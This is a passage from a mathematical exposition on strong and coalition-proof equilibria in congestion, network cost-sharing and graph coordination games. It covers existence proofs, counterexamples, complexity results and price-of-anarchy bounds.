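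Other Nash equilibria of the same game may not be strong. In the example with two roads that both cost less when shared, only one of the two Nash equilibria was strong.

Players with different destinations cannot all share one route. For series-parallel networks, Holzman and Monderer adapt an induction from Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007), *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*. They prove that there is a strong equilibrium in which every player who travels from source to sink pays the least they could in any outcome.

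If the network consists of two parts in series, each part has such an equilibrium, and all players start at the source, then no coalition can profitably deviate from the two equilibria combined. Every player who enters the second part has crossed the whole of the first, and so has the lowest possible cost there. If any of these players join a profitable deviation, they must all gain in the second part, which contradicts the equilibrium there. If none of them joins, the coalition gains entirely within the first part, which contradicts the equilibrium of that part.

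If the two parts are in parallel instead, all the players who travel from source to sink take the part where their lowest possible cost is smaller. They cannot do better, and the other players cannot leave their own part.

This can fail on the bridge. Let O be the origin, M and N the two middle points and T the far end. Arc OM costs a player 4 if used alone and 0 if shared, and MN costs 5 if used alone and 1 if shared. The other arcs have constant costs of 3 for ON, 2 for MT and 4 for NT. Player 1 travels from O to T and player 2 from O to N. The table gives player 1's cost first, then player 2's.

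| Player 1's route | Player 2 takes O–N | Player 2 takes O–M–N |
|---|---|---|
| O–M–T | 6, 3 | 2, 5 |
| O–N–T | 7, 3 | 7, 9 |
| O–M–N–T | 13, 3 | 5, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium has costs 6 and 3, but both players gain by moving together to the outcome with costs 5 and 1, from which Player 1 would switch to O–M–T. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium.

On the double detour, trouble arises only when origins differ too. Suppose users split the cost of each arc equally, which fits the costs described by Epstein and colleagues. The first half offers a direct arc costing 2 or a path whose arcs cost 1 and then 3. The second half offers a direct arc costing 2 or a path whose arcs cost 3 and then 1. Player 1 travels from the start to the middle of the second path, and player 2 travels from the middle of the first path to the end. Player 1 therefore has to use the arc costing 3 on the second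 path, and player 2 has to use the arc costing 3 on the first.

In the first half, player 1 takes the direct arc at a cost of 2, because joining player 2 would cost her 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Player 2 does the same in the second half, so each has a total cost of 5. If both take the paths instead, they share both expensive arcs and each has a total cost of 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. Joining the other player raises a player's own cost by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 1.5, so neither joins alone, but both gain if they both join.

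### Sharing the cost of building a network

In the fair connection games of Epstein and colleagues, users split a fixed cost equally, such as the cost of a cable. This is a special kind of falling cost, and strong equilibria exist in more cases than they do for falling costs in general. For example, every such game on the bridge with a common origin has one. The conditions in the table remain sufficient for these games, but they are not all necessary.

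Strong equilibria in these games are also never very wasteful. Epstein and colleagues prove that the total cost of a strong equilibrium is at most

$$H(n) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

times the lowest possible total. For ten players, this is about 2.9. A Nash equilibrium can be ten times as expensive as the optimum: if two arcs cost 1 and 10 and all ten players use the second, each pays 1 and nobody gains by moving alone.

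The proof uses Rosenthal's potential, even though the potential does not track group moves. Let *s* be a strong equilibrium and *o* an outcome with the lowest total cost. If all players moved from *s* to their routes in *o*, at least one would not gain. Call this player *n*. If the others moved while player *n* stayed, at least one of them would not gain. Call that player *n* − 1, and continue until everyone has a number.

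At *s*, player *k* pays no more than she would if players 1 to *k* switched to their routes in *o* and the others kept their routes in *s*. The others can only lower her cost, so she also pays no more than she would if players 1 to *k* used their routes in *o* and no one else played. That cost is the amount by which the potential rises when player *k* joins players 1 to *k* − 1. These increases add up to the potential of *o*, so the total cost of *s* is at most that potential. An arc that costs *p* and has *m* users in *o* adds *p*·*H*(*m*) to the potential, which is at most *p*·*H*(*n*), so the total cost of *s* is at most *H*(*n*) times that of *o*.

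### When costs rise with use

When costs rise with congestion, there may be no strong equilibrium even with only two players who travel between the same two points. Suppose two drivers pass through two towns in turn. In each town, the main road costs 1 for a driver alone and 4 each for two, while the bypass always costs 5. The main road is better in each town whatever the other driver does, so in the only Nash equilibrium both drivers take both main roads, at a cost of 8 each. This equilibrium is not strong, because each driver's cost falls to 5 + 1 = 6 if they take the bypass in different towns. With only one town, they could not both gain, because a driver who took the bypass would have a cost of 5 instead of 4.

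In the two-town example, players choose between two arcs and then between two more. *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2008) gives this network as an example that is not extension-parallel. Holzman and Law-Yone (2003) showed in *Network structure and strong equilibrium in route selection games* that every network outside the extension-parallel class has games of this kind with no strong equilibrium.

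In an extension-parallel network, the routes from source to sink form a tree. Each arc labels one node below the root, and each route corresponds to a branch from the root to a leaf. A parallel join merges the roots of two trees, and a series join with a single arc inserts that arc just below the root. For example, if arc *e* leads to a choice of *f* or *g*, and a direct arc *h* runs from source to sink, then the root has *e* and *h* below it, and *e* has *f* and *g* below it. Two routes may share arcs at the top of their branches, but they share none below the point where the branches separate.

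This structure makes every Nash equilibrium strong. The proof is shortest when all players have the same origin and destination. Suppose a coalition can profitably deviate from a Nash equilibrium, and let *i* be a member whose cost at the equilibrium is highest. We follow *i*'s equilibrium branch down from the root and stop just before the first arc that has fewer users after the deviation.

The arc where we stop has not lost users, but one of the arcs directly below it has, so another arc directly below it must have gained some. If we stop at the root, this still holds because the number of players does not change. Any arc that has gained users and does not end at a leaf has an arc directly below it that has also gained users, so we can continue down to a leaf. The resulting route follows *i*'s old route to the stopping point and then uses only arcs that have gained users. Since the last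 arc of this route has gained users, some member *j* of the coalition uses the route after the deviation.

Suppose *i* had moved to this route alone. The shared arcs would have had as many users as before, and the others one more, so no arc on the route would have had more users than it has after the group's deviation. Then *i*'s cost would have been at most *j*'s cost now, which is less than *j*'s cost before the deviation. Since *i*'s cost before the deviation was at least *j*'s, *i* could have gained by moving alone, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium. If no arc on *i*'s old branch loses users, the same comparison works with her old route, which some member still uses after the deviation.

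If players have different origins and destinations, *i* may not be able to use *j*'s route. Holzman and Monderer deal with this by adding a fixed stretch at each end of every player's route, so that all the routes run from source to sink. They then find a cycle of coalition members in which each can use the next one's route, and compare costs within that cycle. They cannot treat the longer routes as a new game, because a player's cost would then include congestion on stretches she does not travel.

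On extension-parallel networks with rising costs, players who move one at a time always end at a strong equilibrium, so these games are c-weakly acyclic.

### Conditions on the allowed sets

Holzman and Law-Yone's 1997 paper covers congestion games in which the allowed sets need not be routes. If costs rise with the number of users, a strong equilibrium is guaranteed to exist unless there are two resources *x* and *y* such that, among all the players' allowed sets, one contains both, another contains *x* but not *y*, and a third contains *y* but not *x*. The main roads in the two towns are such a pair, since a driver can take both or either one alone. The collections of sets with no such pair are exactly those that a tree can represent.

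In *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find a much stricter condition for falling costs. The forbidden configuration now consists of one set that contains both resources, another that contains *x* but not *y*, and a third that does not contain *x*, whether or not it contains *y*. Without it, any resource in two of the sets is in all of them. Everyone has to use these shared resources, so they don't affect the choice, and the remaining resources in each set act as one. So essentially only games in which each player picks a single resource are guaranteed to have a strong equilibrium.

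For those games, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz compute a strong equilibrium with a simple procedure. They calculate what each resource would cost if all the players who can use it did so. They then choose the resource with the lowest such cost, assign to it all the players who can use it, and repeat with the remaining players and resources. The first group has the lowest cost possible in the game, so none of its members will join a deviation. The same then holds for the second group, and so on.

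This is consistent with the table, where falling costs guarantee a strong equilibrium on all networks if players share an origin and a destination. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz allow any assignment of sets to players, including ones that bar players from particular arcs.

In a version of their example, two players travel between the same two points and split the cost of any arc they share. The routes are a direct arc that costs 3.5, or an arc that costs 3 followed by one of two arcs that cost 1 and 3. Player 1 may not use the direct arc, and player 2 may not use the arc that costs 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 takes the route with the arc that costs 1 and pays 4, while player 2 takes the direct arc and pays 3.5. They would each pay 3 if they shared the two arcs that cost 3, but player 1 would then switch back to the arc that costs 1, so there is no strong equilibrium. Without the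 restrictions, they could share the direct arc for 1.75 each, and no outcome would be cheaper for either of them.

The condition on sets can also be too strict when locations determine which sets a player can choose. Suppose that arc *e* leads to a choice between *f* and *g*. One player travels the whole way, one uses only *e*, and one starts after *e*. The sets {*e*, *f*}, {*e*} and {*f*} form a forbidden configuration for rising costs. But the network is extension-parallel, so every game with rising costs on it has a strong equilibrium.

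### Limits on how many can use an arc

Capacities cause a similar problem. If players split the cost of an arc that has room for only two, each player's cost falls when a second joins but becomes prohibitive with a third. Feldman and Geri, in *Do Capacity Constraints Constrain Coalitions?*, study such games with a common origin and destination. A Nash equilibrium exists if the network has room for all the players. A strong equilibrium exists if there are no capacities, but may not exist if there are.

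Their example has two players and a network of the same shape as the one with the bans. The direct arc costs 1 and has room for one player. The other route starts with an arc that costs 1.2, followed by either an arc that costs 0.1 and has room for one player or an arc that costs 0.5. At the only Nash equilibrium, one player takes the direct arc and pays 1, and the other pays 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3. If they split the cost of the 1.2 arc, the first can pay 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and the second 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Both gain, but the second player would then move to the empty direct arc and pay 1.

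Feldman and Geri prove that a strong equilibrium is guaranteed to exist exactly when the network is a series of stages, each offering a choice between separate paths. At each stage, their procedure finds the path that would be cheapest per person if as many of the remaining players as possible used it, assigns that many players to it, and repeats this for those who are left. The same players get the cheapest paths at every stage, so the first player already pays the least possible and has no reason to join a deviation. Given this, the second player cannot gain from deviating either, and the same argument applies to each later player in turn.

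A strong equilibrium is guaranteed to exist on the same networks if players share only an origin. When both origins and destinations may differ, the guarantee holds only if at most one stage has paths longer than a single arc.

Capacities also affect the bound on total cost. The factor *H*(*n*) still holds on the networks that guarantee a strong equilibrium and on extension-parallel ones, if the players share an origin and a destination. On other series-parallel networks the factor can come arbitrarily close to *n*, and on networks that are not series-parallel it is unbounded, even with two players.

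### When players have their own cost functions

So far, all users of a resource have had the same cost for using it. Suppose instead that each player picks one resource from a common list and has their own cost function for each resource, which rises with the number of users. For example, the same congestion may bother one driver more than another. Milchtaich (1996) showed in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* that these games always have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, but that best replies can cycle.

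In the following example, each of three players has a favourite resource, which costs the player 1 if used alone, 4 if shared by two players, and 5 if shared by all three. Each player also has a fallback, which costs 2, 3 and 5 in the same cases. The remaining resource costs the player 10 regardless of how many players use it.

| Player | Favourite | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *A* | *C* |
| 2 | *B* | *A* |
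| 3 | *C* | *B* |

Best replies can go round in six steps, with the mover written above each arrow:

$$(C,B,B)\xrightarrow{1}(A,B,B)\xrightarrow{2}(A,A,B)\xrightarrow{3}(A,A,C)\xrightarrow{1}(C,A,C)\xrightarrow{2}(C,B,C)\xrightarrow{3}(C,B,B)$$

So the game does not have the FIP and has no potential of any kind. But player 3 also wants to move at (*A*, *B*, *B*), and if she goes first, she switches to *C*. Everyone then has their favourite at a cost of 1, and play ends at a strong equilibrium. Milchtaich's 1996 paper proves that from every starting point, some path of best replies reaches a Nash equilibrium.

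Konishi, LeBreton and Weber (1997) proved in *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry* that a strong equilibrium always exists too. They assume that players care only about who shares their own strategy, that only the number of these players matters, and that more of them never help. If any one of these assumptions fails, even a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium may not exist.

Milchtaich (1998), in *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable*, gives a short argument that leads from any Nash equilibrium to a strong one. Suppose that a coalition can profitably deviate from a Nash equilibrium. If some resource gains users, at least one member has moved there. She does no better than if she had moved there alone, so she could have gained alone, which contradicts Nash equilibrium. So no resource gains users. Since the number of players is fixed, none loses any either, and the members have only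 exchanged places.

The costs of players outside the coalition therefore stay the same. The new outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, because no player's cost has risen and the cost of moving to any resource is unchanged. Each exchange lowers the total cost, so after finitely many exchanges no coalition can gain. In the example, (*C*, *A*, *B*) is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uses their fallback at a cost of 2, and one exchange among all three gives everyone their favourite.

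Together with the best-reply paths, this shows that every such game is c-weakly acyclic. These games therefore have strong equilibria even when they have no potential. According to *Congestion games with player-specific constants*, a potential exists when players choose among parallel links and each player's cost combines a common function of congestion with a personal constant. The example is not of this type, because sharing *A* adds 3 to player 1's cost but 1 to player 2's.

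Personal cost functions cause much more trouble when costs fall with use. Milchtaich (1998) gives a game with three players and three resources in which sharing a resource lowers its users' costs. Player 1 chooses between resources 1 and 2, player 2 between 2 and 3, and player 3 between 3 and 1. Each player prefers the second resource listed only if the player with the same number as that resource is using it. If player 2 is on resource 2, player 1 joins her, so player 3 chooses 3, and player 2 then wants to move to 3. If player 2 is on 3, player 1 chooses 1, player 3 joins him, and player 2 then wants to move back to 2. The game therefore has no pure Nash equilibrium, and so no strong equilibrium.

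### Fixed groups and weakly profitable moves

All these theorems count a group's deviation only if every member gains. Stable outcomes are much rarer if we also count deviations that benefit some members and harm none. As we saw, Caskurlu and colleagues prove that they exist for identical resources with rising costs when the players are divided into groups in advance and only those groups can deviate. Such an outcome is called a partition equilibrium.

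The proof covers games in which each player picks one resource from a personal list. It ranks outcomes by how evenly the players are spread over the resources, and breaks ties by how evenly the members of each fixed group are spread. Every top-ranked outcome is stable against deviations by these groups, by single players and by all players together.

The ranking is not a potential, though, because a group's move can lower the outcome's rank. In one of their examples, 18 players use four resources, which have 4, 4, 5 and 5 users. A group of 13 has 1, 4, 4 and 4 members on them. The group can rearrange itself so that the resources have 5, 5, 4 and 4 users, of whom 2, 5, 3 and 3 are members. One member gains by staying on a resource whose number of users falls from five to four, and nobody in the group is worse off. The overall spread is as even as before, but the group's spread is less even.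 Caskurlu and colleagues conclude that a function that is not a potential may still be useful for proving existence, so its best outcomes are worth checking for stability.

The result depends on both the identical costs and the fixed groups. With just three different convex cost functions, there may be no outcome that is stable in all three senses, even if every player can use every resource. The result can also fail when groups overlap. For example, one player may have to use resource 1 and another resource 2, while a third can use either resource and form a pair with either player. Whichever resource the third player uses, she can move to the other without raising her own cost, which lowers the cost of the player she leaves.

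It also matters that each member's own cost counts, not just the group's total. *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, 2011) considers groups that minimise their members' total cost, like a shipping company with several drivers. If each player picks one resource, costs rise with use and no group has more than two members, a pure Nash equilibrium between the groups exists, but there may be none if a group has three members.

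In their example, a group of three and a single player use two identical resources, where each user's cost is 0, 12, 16 or 18 when there are one, two, three or four users. The group always does best to put two members on one resource and one on the other. Its total cost is then 16 + 16 + 0 = 32 if the single player joins the pair and 3 × 12 = 36 if he joins the lone member. The group therefore wants its pair to be where the single player is, but he wants to avoid the pair because his cost is 16 with them and 12 with the lone member. This is matching pennies again, so there is no pure equilibrium. If the members care only about their own costs, any outcome with two players on each resource is a partition equilibrium, because a member's cost can fall below 12 only if the other three players share a resource, which raises their costs to 16 each.

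## Showing that no strong equilibrium exists, and choosing a weaker guarantee

A game may have no strong equilibrium. To prove that a game has none, we have to show that from every outcome some coalition has a profitable deviation. There are two usual ways to do this without listing every outcome.

### One Nash equilibrium and one coalition

Every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so we only need to check the Nash equilibria. If a game has just one, finding a coalition that gains by deviating from it proves that no strong equilibrium exists. The earlier proofs for the two-road game and the bridge game did this, with the pair of players as the coalition.

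The method is quickest when some players have a dominant strategy, one that is strictly best whatever the others do. We can fix those players' choices and look for Nash equilibria in the smaller game. If the game has no Nash equilibrium, as on the three-player ring with bonuses, we don't need to consider coalitions of two or more.

### Cases and symmetry

When a game has several Nash equilibria, we must find a coalition that can profitably deviate from each one, though symmetry can reduce the work. Apt and colleagues use this approach to show that a coordination game with ten players and four colours has no 3-equilibrium and therefore no strong equilibrium.

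Four players *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* stand in a ring in that order. Two more, *P* and *Q*, are neighbours of all four ring players but not of each other. Each ring player has an assigned colour and can choose either that colour or the one assigned to the player before them. Each also has an outer neighbour who always chooses the ring player's assigned colour.

| Player | Colours | Colour of outer neighbour |
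|---|---|---|
| *A* | *a*, *d* | *a* |
| *B* | *b*, *a* | *b* |
| *C* | *c*, *b* | *c* |
| *D* | *d*, *c* | *d* |
| *P* | *a*, *c* | none |
| *Q* | *b*, *d* | none |

The six inner players have two colours each, so there are 64 outcomes. The game stays the same if we move every ring player one place round the ring, swap *P* and *Q*, and change *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *a*. If *P* was on *a* and *Q* on *b*, this puts *P* on *c* and *Q* on *b*, and repeating it leads through all four combinations of choices by *P* and *Q*. We can therefore assume that *P* is on *a* and *Q* on *b*, which leaves 16 outcomes.

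With these choices, *A* earns at least 2 on *a*, from the outer neighbour and *P*, and at most 1 on *d*, so if *A* is on *d*, it gains by moving to *a* alone. In the other eight outcomes *A* is on *a*, and for each one the table gives a coalition that gains by deviating.

| *B* | *C* | *D* | Profitable deviation | Movers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* or *d* | *B* to *b* | 2 to 3 |
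| *a* | *c* | *d* | *Q* to *d* | 0 to 1 |
| *a* | *c* | *c* | *D* and *Q* to *d* | 1 to 2, 0 to 1 |
| *b* | *b* | *d* | *C*, *D* and *P* to *c* | 2 to 3, 1 to 2, 1 to 2 |
| *b* | *b* | *c* | *D* to *d* | 0 to 1 |
| *b* | *c* | *d* | *C* to *b* | 1 to 2 |
| *b* | *c* | *c* | *P* to *c* | 1 to 2 |

No coalition in the table has more than three members, so the game has no 3-equilibrium. Apt and colleagues instead divide the cases by whether three inner neighbours all share a colour, and they miss the case where *A*, *B* and *P* choose *a*, *Q* chooses *d* and *C* chooses *b*. Their theorem still holds, because *C* earns 0 in that case and gains by switching to *c*.

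In the row with three movers, *B*, *C* and *Q* share colour *b*, and the only coalition that can gain is *C*, *D* and *P* together. *A*, *B* and *Q* already earn at least as much as their other colour could ever give them, and each of *C*, *D* and *P* needs the other two to move as well. After these three move to *c*, the outcome has the same pattern one place further round the ring. Four such moves lead back to the start, and nobody has any other profitable move along the way, so play that reaches this loop never leaves it.

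A coalition limit of 2 is not always where existence stops. The eight-player coordination game described earlier, in which four players choose *a* and four choose *b*, has a 4-equilibrium but no 5-equilibrium. Apt and colleagues prove this by elimination:

1. Players 4 and 5 are neighbours of each other and share all their other neighbours. If their colours differ, whichever earns no more than the other gains by copying the other. So they must match, and by symmetry we can assume that both choose *b*.
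2. Players 2 and 3 then gain by choosing *b* if they have not already done so.
3. If player 8 is on *b*, players 1, 6 and 7 earn nothing, and all four gain by moving to *a*. So player 8 is on *a*, and players 1, 6 and 7 follow.
4. This leaves one outcome, and players 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 gain by leaving it for *c*.

Apt and colleagues found games in which existence stops after 2 and after 4, and left the other limits open.

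### Why there is no quick general test

If a game is written out as a full payoff table, we can easily decide whether it has a strong equilibrium in pure strategies by drawing the coalitional improvement graph and looking for a sink. The problem becomes hard when a short description, such as a graph with lists of colours, stands for a huge table, or when players may randomise.

Apt and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coordination game on a directed graph has a strong equilibrium is NP-complete, even if all edges have the same weight and there are no bonuses. A proposed strong equilibrium can be checked quickly by running Algorithm 2 once for each colour, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every such game whether one exists unless P = NP.

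The proof translates a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a game. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. The game represents the formula as follows:

- Each variable becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false". No edge leads to this player, who always earns 0 and so never joins a profitable deviation.
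- Each clause becomes a ring of three players with the same pattern of best replies as the three-player ring that has no Nash equilibrium. Each of the three stands for one of the clause's three conditions.
- Each ring player also has the colour that would make their condition true, and an edge of weight 4 from the variable it concerns. For the condition "not *x*₃", for example, the extra colour is "false".

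Apt and colleagues set the other payoffs so that a ring player can always get 2 from their old colours. The extra colour is worth choosing only if it matches the variable player's colour, in which case it is the best choice.

If the variable players' choices make some clause false, none of the three players in its ring wants the extra colour, so those three play a game that has no equilibrium. If the choices make every clause true, at least one player in each ring settles on the extra colour, which breaks the ring. The remaining players then form a graph without directed cycles, and every coordination game on such a graph has a strong equilibrium. The game therefore has a strong equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. To remove the weights, Apt and colleagues replace an edge of weight *w* with *w* extra players who each copy the player at the start of the edge.

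When players can randomise, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is hard even with two or three players. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, credit Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm with the proof that the problem is NP-complete for symmetric two-player games. For three players, Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* that it is complete for the existential theory of the reals. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class contains NP and is probably larger.

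Polynomials arise because a player's expected payoff depends on the product of the other two players' probabilities. Equilibrium probabilities can therefore be irrational, so a proposed solution may have no short exact form to check. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, the proof starts from the question of whether a three-player game has a Nash equilibrium in which every player's expected payoff is 0.

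### Limiting the size of coalitions

If a game has no strong equilibrium, or nobody can find one, the next step is to weaken the requirement. Coalition-proof equilibrium ignores deviations that would not last, and partition equilibrium lets only certain fixed groups deviate. If large groups are unlikely to organise, a *k*-equilibrium may be enough.

In coordination games on undirected graphs, a 2-equilibrium always exists. By a lemma of Apt and colleagues, a coalition's profitable move can fail to raise the number of same-coloured edges only if the coalition contains a cycle. Two players cannot form a cycle, so every profitable move by one or two players raises the count, and any outcome with the highest count is a 2-equilibrium. In the ten-player game the highest count is 7, and the four outcomes in the loop reach it.

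If no two cycles in the graph share an edge, the game also has a 3-equilibrium. More generally, it has a *k*-equilibrium, where *k* is the length of the shortest cycle. Both results require the edges to have equal weights. The earlier triangle game, whose edges have weights 1 and 2, does not even have a 2-equilibrium.

A limit on coalition size also affects how good the outcome is for the players as a whole. Suppose every player has a private colour and all share a common one. If everyone chooses their private colour, nobody gains by moving alone, but all payoffs are 0. So the total payoff at a Nash equilibrium can be zero while the best possible total is large. At a *k*-equilibrium with *k* of at least 2, Apt and colleagues prove that the best possible total is at most

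$$\frac{2(n-1)}{k-1}$$

times the total at the equilibrium.

The proof numbers players in the same way as the proof of the bound for connection games. Let *s* be a *k*-equilibrium, *o* an outcome with the highest total payoff, and *K* any coalition of *k* players. We can number the members of *K* so that each player *j* would not gain if players 1 to *j* switched to their colours in *o* and everyone else kept their colours in *s*. Player *j*'s payoff in *s* is therefore at least the number of lower-numbered neighbours in *K* who share *j*'s colour in *o*. Summed over *K*, the members' total payoff in *s* is at least the number of same-coloured edges that *o* has inside *K*.

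Now add this up over all coalitions of size *k*. Each player belongs to $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of them, and each edge lies inside $\binom{n-2}{k-2}$. Write *W* for the total payoff, which is twice the number of same-coloured edges. Then

$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}\,W(s) \;\ge\; \binom{n-2}{k-2}\,\frac{W(o)}{2}.$$

The first binomial coefficient is (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1) times the second, which gives the bound.

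The bound is nearly exact. Suppose *k* core players are neighbours of everyone, and the other *n* − *k* players are neighbours only of the core. Core players can choose *a* or *c*, and the others *b* or *c*. If the core chooses *a* and the others *b*, each core player earns *k* − 1. If a coalition of at most *k* players switches to *c*, each core member in it gets at most *k* − 1 matches, so this is a *k*-equilibrium. With ten players and *k* = 4, the total payoff is 12, compared with 60 if everyone chose *c*. The ratio is 5 and the bound is 6. In general, the ratio in this example is exactly 1 less than the bound.

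| Coalition limit, 100 players | Worst ratio of best total to equilibrium total |
|---|---|
| 1 | unbounded |
| 2 | between 197 and 198 |
| 10 | between 21 and 22 |
| 34 | between 5 and 6 |
| 100 | 2 |

For strong equilibria, the worst ratio is exactly 2. A ring of four players reaches it when three can choose *a* or *b* and the fourth can choose only *a*. If the three choose *b*, they earn 1, 2 and 1 and the fourth earns 0, for a total of 4. The middle player already earns 2 and would not gain by moving to *a*, and if the other two moved without that player, they would still earn 1 each. The outcome is therefore a strong equilibrium, although everyone would earn 2 if all chose *a*, for a total of 8.

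These ratios apply only if a *k*-equilibrium exists. In the ten-player game, none exists when *k* is 3 or more, so the ratios give no guarantee.

### Ignoring small gains

People may not bother to organise a group move for a small gain. Rahn and Schäfer (2015), in *Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games*, count a deviation only if it multiplies every member's payoff by at least some factor α. An outcome is an α-approximate *k*-equilibrium if no coalition of at most *k* players has such a deviation. Their games are more general than coordination games on graphs. Each pair of neighbours plays its own two-player game, in which both always get the same non-negative payoff, and players may also have individual preferences among their strategies.

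Rahn and Schäfer prove that if α is at least 2, every sequence of such deviations ends, whatever the size of the coalitions. An approximate strong equilibrium therefore always exists. If α is less than 2, the sequences can go on forever.

The factor 2 comes from the exact potential of these games, which counts each pair's common payoff once and adds the players' individual bonuses. The part of the potential that a coalition's move affects is always between half the members' total payoff and the full total, because payoffs between two members count twice in the total and once in the potential. If every member's payoff more than doubles, half the new total exceeds the old total, so the potential must rise. When payoffs exactly double, the potential can stay the same, but Rahn and Schäfer's theorem covers that case too.

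The weighted triangle game shows how play can loop for some values of α below 2. At each step, two players move together, and their payoffs rise from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2, so the smaller factor is 1.5. If the triangle's edges weigh about 1.618 times as much as the outer edges, instead of twice as much, each step multiplies both movers' payoffs by about 1.618. Play can then loop forever for any α up to that number.

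In the ten-player game, each of the four outcomes in the loop is stable against every coalition if α is more than 1.5, because the only coalition that can gain includes a player whose payoff rises from 2 to 3. So although the game has no 3-equilibrium, it has outcomes that are fairly close to strong equilibria.

The welfare bound becomes 2α(*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1), so an approximate strong equilibrium with α = 2 may have only a quarter of the best possible total. Rahn and Schäfer show that someone who can dictate the strategies of *k* players can reduce the worst ratio at a Nash equilibrium to *n*/*k*.

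### Minimising the largest average gain

Instead of fixing a tolerance in advance, Liu and colleagues look for the plan that makes the temptation to deviate as small as possible. A plan here is a correlated agreement with a mediator, like those of Moreno and Wooders. For each coalition and each joint move, they calculate how much the members would gain on average if they ignored the mediator and made that move regardless of the draw. The best plan minimises the largest of these averages:

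$$\max_{K}\;\max_{s'_K}\;\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(s'_K,s_{-K})-p_i(s)\big].$$

Here *s* is the joint strategy that the mediator draws. A best plan exists in every finite game because the largest average gain varies continuously with the probabilities and the set of possible plans is closed and bounded.

The main example is a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 0.6, and if both defect, each gets 0.2. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. The table gives the largest gain a player can make alone and the largest average gain the pair can make together.

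| Plan | One player | Pair | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A fair coin decides who defects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the coin toss, each player has an expected payoff of 0.5. A player who always defects instead gets 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, which averages 0.6. If both agree to always cooperate, each also gets 0.6.

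No other plan does as well. Suppose the plan has both players cooperate with probability *x*, one of them defect with probability *y*, and both defect with probability *z*. A player who always defects gains 0.4*x* + 0.1*y*, averaged over the two players. The pair gains 0.1*y* + 0.4*z* on average by always cooperating. The mean of these two numbers is

$$0.2x+0.1y+0.2z = 0.1+0.1(x+z),$$

since the three probabilities add up to 1. The largest gain is therefore at least 0.1, and it can equal 0.1 only if exactly one player always defects. The coin must also be fair, or the player who cooperates more often would gain more than 0.1 by defecting.

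The plan also has a higher total payoff than the Nash equilibrium, 1 instead of 0.4. Liu and colleagues use the same method to calculate the highest total payoff players can achieve when each player may gain up to a given amount by deviating alone. In this game, the highest total is 0.4 if no gain is allowed and 1 if a gain of 0.1 is allowed. Reaching the maximum of 1.2 requires allowing a gain of 0.4.

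In the two-road game, the smallest possible value is 0.5, and many plans achieve it. For example, the drivers can toss a coin to decide who takes road *a*, or both can take *a* half the time and *b* the other half. Under either plan, a driver who always takes *a* instead saves 0.5 on average, and so does each driver if both always take *b* instead. If the plan is for both to always take *a* or both to always take *b*, the largest gain is 1.

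### What the average measures

The average is appropriate if members of a coalition can compensate each other, because a large gain for one can then offset another's loss. If they cannot, the average may count harmless deviations as threats. In the earlier game with three players in a line, whose ends are fixed on *a* and *b*, both outcomes are strong equilibria. But if the middle player is on *a*, the middle and right players would together gain 1 if the middle player switched to *b*, an average of 0.5. Choosing the middle player's colour by a coin toss halves this average to 0.25, so the criterion ranks the coin toss above either strong equilibrium.

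The plan also works only if players commit before the draw. In the prisoner's dilemma, once the coin has chosen who defects, the other player expects 0 and can get 0.2 by defecting too. The plan is suitable if players must decide in advance whether to follow the mediator, or if a machine carries out the instructions.

Liu and colleagues also consider the criterion closest to strong equilibrium, which measures a coalition's deviation by the smallest gain among its members. They prove that approximating the best plan under this criterion is NP-hard even when the game has few joint strategies. If the average gain is used instead, a linear program finds the best plan in time polynomial in the number of joint strategies. The program has one variable for the probability of each joint strategy, one for the largest average gain, and one constraint for each possible move by each coalition.

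### An algorithm for sparse games

The linear program is impractical for large games because it needs a variable for every joint strategy. Liu and colleagues' algorithm avoids this when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. It uses a graph that joins two players if some player's payoff depends on the choices of both. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. The definition covers the graph with overlapping sets of players, called bags, and arranges them in a tree. Any two joined players must share a bag, and the bags that contain a given player must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest bag minus 1, in the arrangement that makes this number smallest.

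For example, suppose 20 players in a line play a coordination game with their neighbours, each choosing one of three colours. A player's payoff depends on at most three consecutive players, so the bags can be the 18 sets of three consecutive players, and the treewidth is 2. Each bag has 27 combinations of colours, which makes 486 in total, compared with almost 3.5 billion joint strategies in the game.

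The algorithm treats the search for a plan as a game between a planner, who chooses a joint strategy, and a deviator, who chooses a coalition and its move. The deviator wins the coalition's average gain and the planner loses it. They play many rounds:

1. The planner chooses the joint strategy that would have done best against all the deviator's past choices, after adding some random noise to the scores.
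2. The deviator does the same against the planner's past choices.
3. After the last round, the plan is to draw one of the planner's past choices at random.

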